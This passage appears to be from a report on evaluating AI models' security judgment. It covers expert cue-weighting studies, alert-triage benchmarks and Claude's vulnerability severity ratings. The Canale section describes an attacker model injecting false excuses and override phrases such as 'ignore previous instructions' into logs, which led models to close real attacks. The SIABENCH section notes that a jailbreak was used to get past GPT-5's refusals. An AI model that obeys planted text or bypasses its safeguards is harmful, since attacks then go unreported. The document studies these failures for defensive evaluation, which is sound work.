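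Brigham recruited 20 police and military experts, 20 personnel managers and 80 students. They rated how threatening each person was from 0 to 100, then divided 100 points among the cues to show how much each cue had mattered. Brigham reduced the student data to 20 cases by resampling, so that the groups compared were equal in size.

The table gives each group's average standardised weights. A weight of 0.2 means that a typical change in the cue moves the rating by a fifth of its usual spread. R² is the square of Rₛ, so it measures how closely a weighted sum fits the ratings.

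| | Experts | Personnel managers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mannerisms | 0.593 | 0.546 | 0.425 |
| Concealment | 0.203 | 0.133 | 0.148 |
| Gender | −0.141 | −0.162 | −0.284 |
| Race | 0.118 | 0.187 | 0.074 |
| Accent | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Dress | 0.079 | 0.058 | 0.162 |
| Age | −0.066 | −0.088 | −0.057 |
| R² | 0.557 | 0.592 | 0.525 |

Nervous behaviour had the most influence in every group. Experts gave significantly more weight to concealment than either other group did, as Brigham had predicted, because a hidden weapon is a constant danger in their work.

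Brigham's other predictions about the experts mostly failed. The experts were not significantly more consistent than the others, as measured by R² (p = 0.19), or significantly better at describing their own weights (p = 0.64). The second comparison is rather weak, because people could only give a cue zero or more points, while the fitted weights could be negative. In describing his method, Brigham doesn't mention removing the minus signs. If he left them in, someone who correctly said that gender mattered could have been counted as mistaken.

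The personnel managers agreed most among themselves. Their average squared distance from their group's weights was 0.09, about half the figure for experts and students (both 0.17). They may have learned similar lessons from hiring and dismissing people, but several also worked for the same large consulting firm. Of the experts, 60% were police officers trained in terrorism response and 40% were military or homeland security staff, and the two groups may look for different things.

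*Assessing threats of violence* found the opposite pattern. In that study, 44 threat assessment professionals, 44 students and 45 other people judged three fictitious cases. The groups gave very similar risk values, but the professionals agreed more with one another. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, treats this agreement as a sign of quality, though people with the same training can share the same mistakes. It adds that the professionals asked for more relevant information when they had the chance. Brigham's participants couldn't ask for any information, and one expert told him it would have helped to know where each person was travelling from and to.

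The study's random combinations make the weights easier to separate, but they can produce people who seem unrealistic, and experts may then stop using the patterns they know. There was no true outcome, so nobody can say whether giving more weight to concealment made the experts more accurate. Race had six categories but a single weight, which depends on how the categories are numbered and could miss a strong reaction to just one of them. Estimating a separate weight for each category would be safer.

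### Applying the method to a model

The number of cases determines how precisely an evaluator can estimate the weights. If the cues are unrelated to one another, the margin of error for one judge's standardised weight, at 95% confidence, is roughly

1.96 × √((1 − R²) ÷ (n − k − 1))

where n is the number of cases and k is the number of cues. With 75 cases, seven cues and an R² of 0.55, the margin is 0.16, so one expert's weight of 0.20 for concealment could plausibly be anything from 0.04 to 0.36. With 500 cases the margin falls to 0.06. Few experts would rate 500 cases, but a model can. A reasonable plan is to average the weights of many panellists who each rate 75 to 100 cases, and to give the model those cases and several hundred more.

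The evaluator should then test the weights on cases that were not used to estimate them. With seven cues and 75 cases, even random ratings would produce an average R² of about 0.09 (7 ÷ 74), because some cues will correlate with the ratings by chance. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, estimated weights from 400 problems and tested them on another 100. In each problem, a model chose between two options that differed on four attributes, such as the safety and efficacy of a drug. The weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on the new problems.

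Freedman and Toni also showed each problem in four versions, combining two orders of the attributes with two orders of the options. The order can affect a model's choices more than the evidence does. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, changing the order of presentation moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 percentage points, while swapping the sources' records moved them by less than one. A security test should vary the order and wording, and also include a cue that can't matter, such as the last digit of the ticket number. A clear weight on that digit would suggest that the cases or the analysis are faulty, or that the model responds to noise.

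A simple weighted sum will miss situational discretion if one cue changes the meaning of another. The evaluator can look for this by crossing two cues. An expert might rate four versions of the database login like this:

| | No new account | New account created |
|---|---|---|
| No approved change | 45 | 85 |
| Approved change | 10 | 80 |

The approval lowers the expert's rating by 35 points in an ordinary session, but by only 5 when the session has created a new account, which moving a database doesn't require. A weighted checklist with no rule for this combination would subtract the average, 20 points, in both cases. If the model's ratings also fall by about 20 points in both, it may have the right average weight but lack the expert's understanding of the case. Unlike C, this comparison doesn't require a known outcome. Seven cues form 21 pairs, so it is better to test only the pairs that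 experts mentioned in interviews.

The weights may also be right in one organisation and wrong in another. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained an open model on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, some written by people and some by AI. The model became better at telling the two apart in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but did worse than guessing on chat messages, where the same features indicated the opposite. Simple classifiers could still separate the chat messages using the model's internal activity, so the information was present in the model but used wrongly in its answers. Similarly, a model trained on a bank's alerts could learn weights that lead to wrong judgments in a hospital.

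Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, applied the full procedure to real decisions. They coded 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights using 45 yes-or-no cues, then compared the court's weights with those of ten models using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity ranged from −0.21 (GPT-5.4-nano) to 0.84 (GPT-5.4-mini), and models with weights closer to the court's also predicted its decisions better. When the researchers described the court's weights in the instructions, GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose by 0.91, so a poor match can sometimes result from missing guidance. But the weights captured only part of how the court decided, and a model could match them without following the court's reasoning in difficult cases.

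### Do models describe their own weights correctly?

Asking a model which evidence it used would take much less work. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) give the most encouraging results in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat, and randomly set how much weight each character gave to different features of the options. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. The researchers then inferred the weights each model was using from new choices and, in separate sessions, asked the model to report them. The reported and inferred weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75.

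However, good decisions don't guarantee accurate reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and tested one of them at two points in its training. At the earlier point, the model's choices followed the intended preferences well (0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). At the later point, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Testing only the decisions would have shown a modest improvement and missed the much larger one in the reports.

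Models do less well when they have to name what mattered most. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the attribute the model named and the one the weights identified matched only 61% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the weights, which were wrong about one choice in five. The models were also fairly small.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, avoided this problem by changing the evidence directly. In one task that resembles security work, models rated the risk of a user's request from 1 to 5 and named the three features that had most influenced the rating, such as social engineering or an attempt to extract data. The researchers then removed each feature to see whether the rating changed, and kept each one while removing the others to see whether the rating stayed the same.

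The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the results of the first test and 0.58 with those of the second. In 26% of the responses, the model left out a feature that mattered more, by the first test, than one it named. This figure looks low partly because each request contained only three or four risky features, so a model that named three left out at most one. When models chose a financial adviser for a client with 18 listed characteristics, the figure was 58%. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 leave out fewer important features but didn't consistently improve how it ranked them.

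These results show that a model's explanation is a useful source of hypotheses but poor evidence on its own. The evaluator can test each hypothesis by changing the cue the model named, as with the hospital analyst. Experts can also misdescribe their judgments, so a fair report would compare the gap between stated and inferred weights for the model and the panel on the same cases.

### When the model should not match the experts

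Matching the experts' weights is worthwhile only if those weights predict actual outcomes. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists three studies in which professionals predicted violence by prisoners or psychiatric patients. Their predictions had correlations of −0.01, 0.12 and 0.18 with what happened, and students' predictions in a fourth study had a correlation of 0.24. Each study had only 33 to 40 cases, so the differences between these figures mean little, but none is high enough to make the professionals' weights a good target.

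Some expert weights would be a bad target for a model even if they predicted outcomes. Brigham notes that police officers are trained to ignore race, yet three of his 20 experts gave it a significant weight, between 0.36 and 0.55. So did seven of the 20 personnel managers, the group whose members agreed most with one another. If these people formed the panel, a model that copied their prejudice would score higher than one that ignored race, and would seem to have better judgment.

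Weller and Barkett met this problem in a well-known set of German credit decisions. The bank had given sex and marital status (0.16) about as much weight as length of employment (0.17), and had also given weight to foreign-worker status (0.13). The five models relied less on these personal details than the bank had. When the researchers described the bank's weights to the models, they moved closer to the bank on legitimate cues such as the applicant's current account, but not on sex or foreign-worker status. The models may have been avoiding discrimination, but they all performed close to chance on the task overall, so they may simply have been bad at adopting the bank's policy.

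Weller and Barkett suggest using the comparison to correct the model where the experts' policy is legitimate, and to examine the policy where it isn't. In a security test, the organisation should decide before scoring which cues the model may use. The evaluator can then remove the effect of any excluded cue from the panel's ratings. For example, if an expert's fitted weights add 12 points whenever the person appears to be Arab, the evaluator subtracts 12 from those ratings before comparing them with the model's. Choosing the cues is a legal and ethical decision, and it can be hard. Men commit most violent crime, so gender may improve predictions in some settings where an organisation still has good reason not to use it.

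The model needs its own check for race, because its explanations won't provide one. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested five models for 11 kinds of bias and found that bias in their written reasoning correlated only moderately with bias in their answers, mostly below 0.6. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a more direct test, which looks for a feature that changes a model's decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other but is never cited in its reasoning. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 500 pairs of descriptions that differ only in apparent race. If the model escalates only the Arab person in 40 pairs and only the white person in 12, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the numbers are 26 and 26, the model is inconsistent but shows no overall bias on these cases.

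Brigham combined race, accent and dress at random, but in real cases they often go together. A model that gives race no weight could therefore still treat people of some races as more threatening because of how they speak. The evaluator should change race, accent and dress together as well as one at a time.

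## Testing the model in a live investigation

A written case supplies the evidence, so it can't test whether the model would have looked for, say, the on-call rota. In a live test, the system starts with an alert and access to a company's logs. It has to decide what to look for, when it has seen enough, and whether to close the alert or escalate it. Question-based benchmarks such as ExCyTIn-Bench also let an agent search, but the question specifies what to find out. A system that would judge the full evidence correctly can still fail a live test because it never finds that evidence.

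### When an alert is worth escalating

Suppose the probability that an alert comes from an attack is p, a missed attack costs M, and a needless escalation costs F. Closing the alert costs p × M on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × F. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed attack is 100 times as harmful as a needless escalation, the threshold for escalating is an attack probability of 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. An analyst who is 97% sure that an alert is harmless should still escalate it.

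The threshold depends on local facts. For a laptop with nothing important on it, a missed intruder might cost only 50 times as much as an escalation, which puts the threshold at about 2%. For an account that can reach the backups, it could be far below 1%. Testers should therefore state the costs and record the system's probability as well as its decision. If the rule produces more alerts than analysts can read, they should start with those with the highest p × M.

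### One model, five ways of investigating

Saimon Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH for *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. It replays four days of recorded company logs that include a multi-stage attack. The AI system being tested receives one alert at a time and can list related alerts, search for a user or an address, count activity over a period and look for unusual patterns. The main test has 1,247 alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 from harmless activity.

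The researchers set up one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, in five ways. The counts below are calculated from their published rates. The score in the last column is 100 points for each missed attack alert plus 1 point for each needless escalation.

| Method | Attack alerts missed | Needless escalations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt: make up to three searches, then decide | 91 | 1 | 9,101 |
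| ReAct: let each result guide the next search | 116 | 15 | 11,615 |
| Self-Consistency: take the majority of three ReAct investigations | 122 | 3 | 12,203 |
| Self-Refine: decide, criticise the decision, revise it | 115 | 65 | 11,565 |
| Chain-of-Verification: decide, answer checking questions, revise | 158 | 69 | 15,869 |
| Simple rule: escalate every alert | 0 | 1,022 | 1,022 |

Direct-Prompt did best of the five but missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Escalating every alert would be better if missing an attack alert is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless escalation.

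That comparison is harsh on the model for two reasons. Nearly a fifth of the alerts came from the attack, far more than most security teams see. If the error rates stayed the same and attack alerts made up less than about 2.4% of the total, Direct-Prompt would do better than escalating everything, even at 100 to 1. Many of the alerts were also related. For example, 126 came from directory enumeration, in which an attacker's program guesses the addresses of pages on a website. An analyst who received one of these could have found the others, so the 91 missed alerts shouldn't be counted as separate missed attacks.

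More computation didn't help. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed the most attack alerts. Majority voting is also a poor fit for unequal costs, because it dismisses an alert that gets one vote in three to escalate, even though that vote implies a probability of attack well above 1%. A rule that escalated an alert whenever any of the five methods did would have missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts and made 143 needless escalations. Its cost would have been 2,743, less than a third of Direct-Prompt's.

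### How the investigations went wrong

The researchers recorded every search, which let them see how the model reached its wrong decisions. It often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. When none of ReAct's searches returned any records, the model closed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Of the 602 misses across the five methods, 211 came from investigations that found no records.

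A search that finds nothing is usually weak evidence. If a search finds nothing for 80% of attacks and 90% of harmless alerts, an empty result should lower the probability of an attack in this sample from 18% to about 16%, still far above a threshold of 1%. The missing antivirus report in the hospital case was informative, though, because a report normally arrived every hour. A good investigator therefore asks whether the search would have found something if the alert were harmless, and whether it would have if the alert were an attack.

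Some attacks may leave fewer traces and be harder to judge. But on the 120 attack alerts where both methods found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. Much of the difference between the two therefore seems to come from what they found rather than how they judged it.

Asking the model to review its own decisions made them less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and introduced 132. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the evidence it already had. Most of the errors Self-Refine introduced were escalations of harmless alerts, while Chain-of-Verification closed many attack alerts that the model had first escalated.

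The model also did not collect stronger evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody may look at a closed alert again. All five methods made roughly as many searches before closing as before escalating, and four of them found fewer records before closing. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before it closed an alert and 1.24 before it escalated one.

### Judgment in the model or in the procedure?

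Tsegai and colleagues then designed a procedure, AIDA, to address these faults. An investigator gathers evidence and proposes a decision. A challenger sees the evidence and the proposal, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A judge then decides or asks for another round of searching. The judge may close an alert only if there is evidence of an innocent explanation or the investigation was thorough enough. GPT-4.1 plays all three roles.

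In one case, the investigator proposed escalating an alert about seven successful email logins within three minutes because they looked scripted. The challenger pointed out that all seven came from one internal address, with no failed attempts, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting. The judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and needlessly escalated 12 harmless ones. If each miss counts as much as 100 needless escalations, its weighted error total is 712, so unlike the simpler methods it does better than escalating everything. Three of the seven missed alerts had log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number, so AIDA could not have distinguished them using the alert alone.

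The challenger and the judge reduced false alarms, but they don't explain the fall in misses. In the main test, the judge overruled the investigator 31 times and prevented a false alarm each time. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the investigator alone caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full procedure. Adding both reviewers cut needless escalations from five to one but used more than five times as many tokens.

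The investigator's instructions are a more likely explanation. In them, the researchers told it that missing an attack is much worse than escalating needlessly, and that finding nothing doesn't show an alert is harmless. They also told it that when an attacker is only scanning for weaknesses, the alert's own text may be the only evidence. Most attack alerts in this test came from scanning, and the researchers had refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. An experienced analyst could write the same advice for a trainee, so some of the improvement may come from checklist knowledge. To find out how much, the researchers would need to run Direct-Prompt with this advice and AIDA without it.

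But advice and procedure aren't enough on their own. The researchers ran all of AIDA with five open models on the 300 alerts. Missed attacks and needless escalations both lower F1. The counts and costs again follow from the published rates.

| Model | F1 | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | Needless escalations (of 246) | Cost at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.952 | 4 | 1 | 401 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.777 | 0 | 31 | 31 |
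| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.717 | 21 | 5 | 2,105 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.656 | 13 | 30 | 1,330 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.098 | 49 | 43 | 4,943 |

The same procedure produced very different results with different models, so the choice of model matters. Which model is best also depends on the measure. Qwen has by far the best F1, but a company that uses the 100-to-1 costs should prefer Gemma, the only one of the five with a total cost below 246, the cost of escalating everything.

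The scores therefore measure the whole system: the model, its instructions, its tools and the order of the steps. This is fine for a company that plans to buy the whole system. Someone who wants to assess the model's own judgment should run several models with and without the advice, and with and without the reviewers, to see how much each part contributes.

### Two detection rules that beat the best system

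ALERT-BENCH's alerts are easy to sort into attacks and harmless activity by the detection rule that raised them. One rule fires when a web server rejects a faulty request, and another fires when the same source sends several. Together they raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones.

Escalating every alert from these two rules and closing everything else would therefore miss five attack alerts and cause no needless escalations. This method, which needs no searches or language model, has an F1 of about 0.99, compared with AIDA's 0.958. If a missed attack counts 100 times as much as a needless escalation, its weighted error total is 500, compared with AIDA's 712.

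This comparison is unfair because anyone choosing the two rules this way has already seen the answers. At another company, a broken link could trigger the same web server alerts all day. It would be fairer to choose the rules using only the 170 alerts on which the researchers refined AIDA's instructions, then test them on the 1,247. That might well produce the same two rules, since they account for nearly all the attack alerts in the larger sample.

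The baseline shows that a system could get an excellent score on this sample by recognising the type of alert, without using any facts about the company. It doesn't show that AIDA did this, but it makes a high F1 here weak evidence of expert judgment. The failure of the five simpler methods is more informative, because GPT-4.1 missed many attacks that a very crude rule would have caught.

The remaining attack alerts would be a better test, but there are only five, of which AIDA caught one. Three came from scanning for network services and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights, which a security team would particularly want to know about.

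AIDA also did well on a second scenario, in which the attack was more varied and included password cracking and data theft. Only 20 of the 337 alerts came from the attack. AIDA caught 19 of them and needlessly escalated two others. The miss shows how much the result depends on the choice of search. The investigator searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once, during a scan of many addresses. It found only the original alert, and both reviewers accepted that incomplete evidence. A search for other requests from the same source might have revealed the scan. The paper doesn't break down this scenario's attack alerts by detection rule, so readers can't apply the same baseline using its published figures.

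Few studies report such a baseline. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares a fixed set of rules with a language model, but on only six invented alerts. The rules caught three of the four alerts that needed escalation, and the model caught all four.

### Tests that hand over the logs

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes SIABENCH, which gives the model an alert and a recording of the network traffic around it, so the model doesn't have to find the right logs. The model analyses the recording with security tools and classifies the alert as real or false. There are 135 alerts in two sets, 55 real and 80 false.

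GPT-5 classified 132 of the 135 alerts correctly. It missed three real alerts and raised no false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet classified 127 correctly, missed one real alert, and wrongly escalated seven. If a missed alert counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, GPT-5's errors total 300 and Claude's total 107, so Claude is the better choice despite its lower accuracy. Escalating every alert would total 80, which is better than either model. There were too few misses to rank the models with confidence, but the results show that choosing by accuracy alone can favor the wrong model.

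On the smaller set, which has 5 real and 30 false alerts, a rule that calls every alert false scores 86%. DeepSeek-Reasoner got the same score, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet classified one more alert correctly.

These results are much better than those in ALERT-BENCH. Newer models explain part of the gap. The recordings may also explain part of it, because a model that is given the relevant traffic can't miss it by searching in the wrong place. To separate these causes, researchers could give the same model the same alerts twice, once with the evidence supplied and once with only a search tool.

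The way the test was run also affected scores on SIABENCH's longer investigations, in which a model answers several questions about one incident. When Jajodia and colleagues asked the questions one at a time instead of all together, GPT-4o's score on network incidents rose from 30% to 51%, and GPT-5's rose from 75% to 88%. Telling the models to reason before each action helped the older ones but made little difference to GPT-5. GPT-5 refused some of the tasks, so the researchers had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. A company that uses GPT-5 without a jailbreak might get those refusals.

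*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found that models raised false alarms, the opposite of the error in ALERT-BENCH. Its benchmark, AuditBench, contains detailed records of what programs did on a computer in 51 scenarios. When triaging alerts from the benchmark's public logs, each of the five models recognised all five attacks, but they also flagged between 8% (GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) and 80% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the 145 harmless stretches of log.

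In 18 of the 19 false alarms that at least four models shared, the models' explanations relied heavily on suspicious names of programs, scripts or tasks. One model took a file called login_keys_64bit.bat as a strong sign that someone was stealing passwords. An analyst who worked at the organization might know what the file was for. Anand and colleagues also found four false alarms that were hard to label with certainty without facts from outside the logs, including changes to a mail program's spam settings.

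Changing how the task was presented could reverse the ranking of the models. A more detailed prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's triage F1 from 0.17 to 0.45 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.22 to 0.13. GPT-5 mini found all three attacks in one set of original logs but none in a condensed version. A model that looks too trusting in one test and too suspicious in another may therefore be responding to how the tests were set up.

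Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes an even larger effect of context. Four models given only a high-level summary of logs that contained an attack recognised none of the malicious cases. Their accuracy on those cases rose sharply when the researchers let one model choose searches from a short list, a second summarise the results and a third decide.

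### Counting attacks instead of alerts

Jérémy Canale's simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026) avoids counting related alerts separately. He simulated a 200-person company based on Google's published descriptions of its systems, then injected 26 types of attack along with harmless activity that resembles them. Other software combines suspicious events into alerts, and a language model decides which of these reach analysts. An attack counts as lost only if the model closes every alert about it.

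In a two-day run, the software detected 39 attacks before any model became involved.

| Set-up | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 9 |

Used without limits or search tools, the two models removed about 90% of the false alarms and lost 31% to 44% of the attacks. Whether a company should accept that trade-off depends partly on how common attacks are. Gemini 4 removed about four false alarms for each attack it lost, which is far too few if missing an attack is 100 times as bad as a needless escalation. But the simulation has about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would see. If attacks were 100 times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, Gemini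 4 would remove about 370 false alarms for each lost attack, enough to outweigh the loss.

Context and tools changed the results here too. Without tables linking people to their accounts and devices, flash-lite caught 21% of all attacks instead of 30%, with the same number of false alarms. With search tools, it caught 47%, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day.

The safest design used a fixed policy to limit the model's authority. The policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only if it was at least 90% confident that they were harmless. In three simulated periods, the system detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It still closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had another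 alert that stayed open. In three new periods, it missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decisions. Most of the protection therefore came from the policy and overlapping alerts, and the model's judgment was less reliable than the first result suggested.

Such a policy works only if the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. The small models that Canale trained reported 90% confidence in every answer, so the confidence limit never stopped them. He suggests that his reward for correct decisions may also have taught them to close too many alerts. A model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm, lost 1 for closing an attack, and gained half a point for sending an attack to an analyst. If the probability of an attack is p, closing scores 1 − 2p on average and escalating scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. The threshold at 100 to 1 is about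 1%. Before this stage of training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen. In six training runs, that figure rose to between 43% and 86%.

In a live investigation, an attacker can also write some of the evidence. Canale had another model act as an attacker. It could change details such as a program's name or the stated reason for an action, and it learned only whether the alert had been closed. Plain commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked. Plausible excuses worked better, such as a claim that engineers had approved a program for an urgent repair. Within eight attempts, they led flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks it had previously escalated. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and no more after four. A live test should include false excuses like these, along with true explanations that the system can confirm in another record.

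### The missing comparison with analysts

None of these studies had human analysts investigate the same alerts as the models under the same conditions. In SIABENCH, 14 security professionals and researchers rated the wording of some questions and the labels for types of attack, but they didn't solve the cases. We therefore don't know what share of the attack alerts an experienced analyst would miss using ALERT-BENCH's search tools.

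Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a model in a live investigation. In *SIR-Bench*, they tested an agent from Amazon Web Services on 794 simulated incidents in cloud systems. It recognised 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, although the second figure works out at about 69% from the results by type of attack. They report that experienced analysts usually recognise 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms.

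The human figures come from records of everyday work, where analysts handled other alerts under time pressure. Those records can include a missed attack only if someone discovered it later, so the analysts' real detection rate may be lower than the records show. The agent may also have had easier cases. The comparison therefore can't show whether the agent or the analysts have better judgment.

Begimher and colleagues also check whether an agent investigated or only reworded the alert, which they call "alert parroting". Security engineers listed the facts that an agent could learn only by searching, such as which files an intruder had opened. In the attack cases, the agent reported 41.9% of these facts, so it often reached the right verdict with less than half of the evidence the engineers expected.

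Researchers have studied analysts' investigations closely, but without comparing them to a model's. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues asked professional first-line analysts at a commercial security operations centre to think aloud while investigating alerts, to learn which information they considered and when. The same method could show whether analysts are also reassured when a search finds nothing.

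Comparing the model directly with human analysts would be practical. At five minutes an alert, an analyst could work through the 300-alert version of ALERT-BENCH in 25 hours, so ten analysts would need 250 hours in total. They should use the same search tools as the model and receive the same short briefing about the company. Since analysts normally know the network they defend, some of them should also have a few days to explore its logs first. Comparing the two groups of analysts would show how much local knowledge helps.

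The organisers should also add the records that ALERT-BENCH lacks, such as job roles and approved changes, and use them to build matched pairs of cases. The two versions of the 3 a.m. login would differ only in the list of approved changes, which the alert would not mention. To get both right, the analyst or the model would have to think to check the list and adjust the decision according to what was or wasn't on it.

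## Comparing the model's severity ratings with real decisions

Records of real security work offer another test of a model's judgment, because the people in them had to act on their decisions. One large public record covers software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, started Project Glasswing, which uses its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic has also used Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and lists the results in a public disclosure ledger.

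Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws on the ledger's dashboard for 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic and the firms had sent 5,087 reports to maintainers, the people who look after the software. A ledger entry can hold severity ratings of the same flaw from Claude, a security firm and the maintainer.

### What each rater can see

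Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains when each severity rating is made. Claude rates a flaw when it first analyses it, before any outsider has reviewed it. A firm rates the flaw during triage, after trying to reproduce it. The maintainer's rating usually comes from the public advisory about the flaw.

Maintainers know how people normally install the software and which attacks the project promises to withstand. Some projects also have their own severity rules. According to Anthropic, Claude doesn't have these rules when it rates a flaw, but the firms take them into account.

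None of the three knows a particular company's network. A maintainer may know that few installations use a certain feature, but not that one hospital depends on it. The ledger therefore shows whether Claude understands the conditions in which software usually runs, which is only part of judging severity for one organisation.

Many entries also lack a rating. Some maintainers ask for reports without waiting for a firm to check them, and by November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone directly to maintainers, who don't have to give a rating.

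The firms' ratings may not be independent of Claude's. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes triage as reproducing a flaw and then reassessing its severity, which suggests the firms see Claude's rating first. If so, they may stay close to it, as the professionals Hagenaars interviewed stayed close to values they were given.

### Five comparisons that seem to conflict

| Date (2026) | Flaws compared | Other rater | Result |
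|---|---|---|---|
| April | 198 reports | Anthropic's contractors | Same rating for 89%, within one level for 98% |
| May | 1,752 that Claude rated high or critical | Security firms | 90.6% were real, 62.4% were real and high or critical |
| May | 27 published flaws | Maintainers and independent scorers | Same rating for 48% |
| September | Ledger entries with both ratings | Maintainers | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% |
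| November | 1,868 ledger entries | Security firms | Same rating for 88.0%, within one level for 97.9% |

The April result comes from Anthropic's launch post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) summarises. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, objects that the announcement presented selected successes and didn't state how often the model flagged harmless code.

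The May figure of 62.4% is the share of all 1,752 findings that were real flaws of high or critical severity, which is a different measure from the 89% figure. Of the other findings, 165 were not real flaws and 493 were real but only medium or low. The firms agreed that 69% of the real flaws were high or critical.

This sample can also reveal only overratings, because it starts with the flaws that Claude rated highly. Some of the gap would appear even between two equally good raters, since selecting one rater's highest ratings also selects flaws that rater overrated. The November table is a fairer check because it includes every severity level.

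| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude rated 302 flaws critical, and the firms agreed on 170 of them (56%). The firms rated only 189 critical in total, so Claude matched 90% of their critical ratings. By the firms' standard, Claude uses "critical" too freely. It also gave the higher rating in 169 of the 225 disagreements. The firms reduced 14 of its critical ratings to low and only 8 to medium, so in some cases Claude may have overlooked a condition that made the flaw nearly harmless.

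Overall, the agreement is good, with a kappa of 0.78 (about 46% agreement would be expected by chance). A team that reviewed only the flaws Claude rated high or critical would skip 38 of the 1,411 flaws that the firms gave those ratings, though the firms rated five of the 38 critical.

But the November table probably overstates the agreement. By May, the firms had already downgraded 493 real flaws from high or critical to medium or low (Anthropic made a few of these assessments itself). The November table contains only 57 such cases. Unless the firms later reversed some of these downgrades, at least 436 are missing from the table.

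The likely reason is that the table covers only flaws in the ledger, which lists those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to high and critical flaws, so one that a firm reduces to medium may not be listed for a long time. Adding the 436 cases would lower exact agreement from 88% to about 71%. But 71% isn't a good estimate of the true figure, because the table also omits flaws on which Claude and the firms agreed. The November figures also include ratings by other Claude models, which may be better or worse than Mythos Preview's.

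The September comparison comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a post for the security company VulnCheck. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers must therefore have downgraded between 40% and 49% of all the flaws from high or critical. Of the flaws Claude rated high or critical, they also rated 47% to 56% high or critical.

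The true gap between Claude's severity ratings and maintainers' could be larger, because a maintainer who thinks a flaw is trivial may fix it without publishing an advisory, often leaving no rating to compare.

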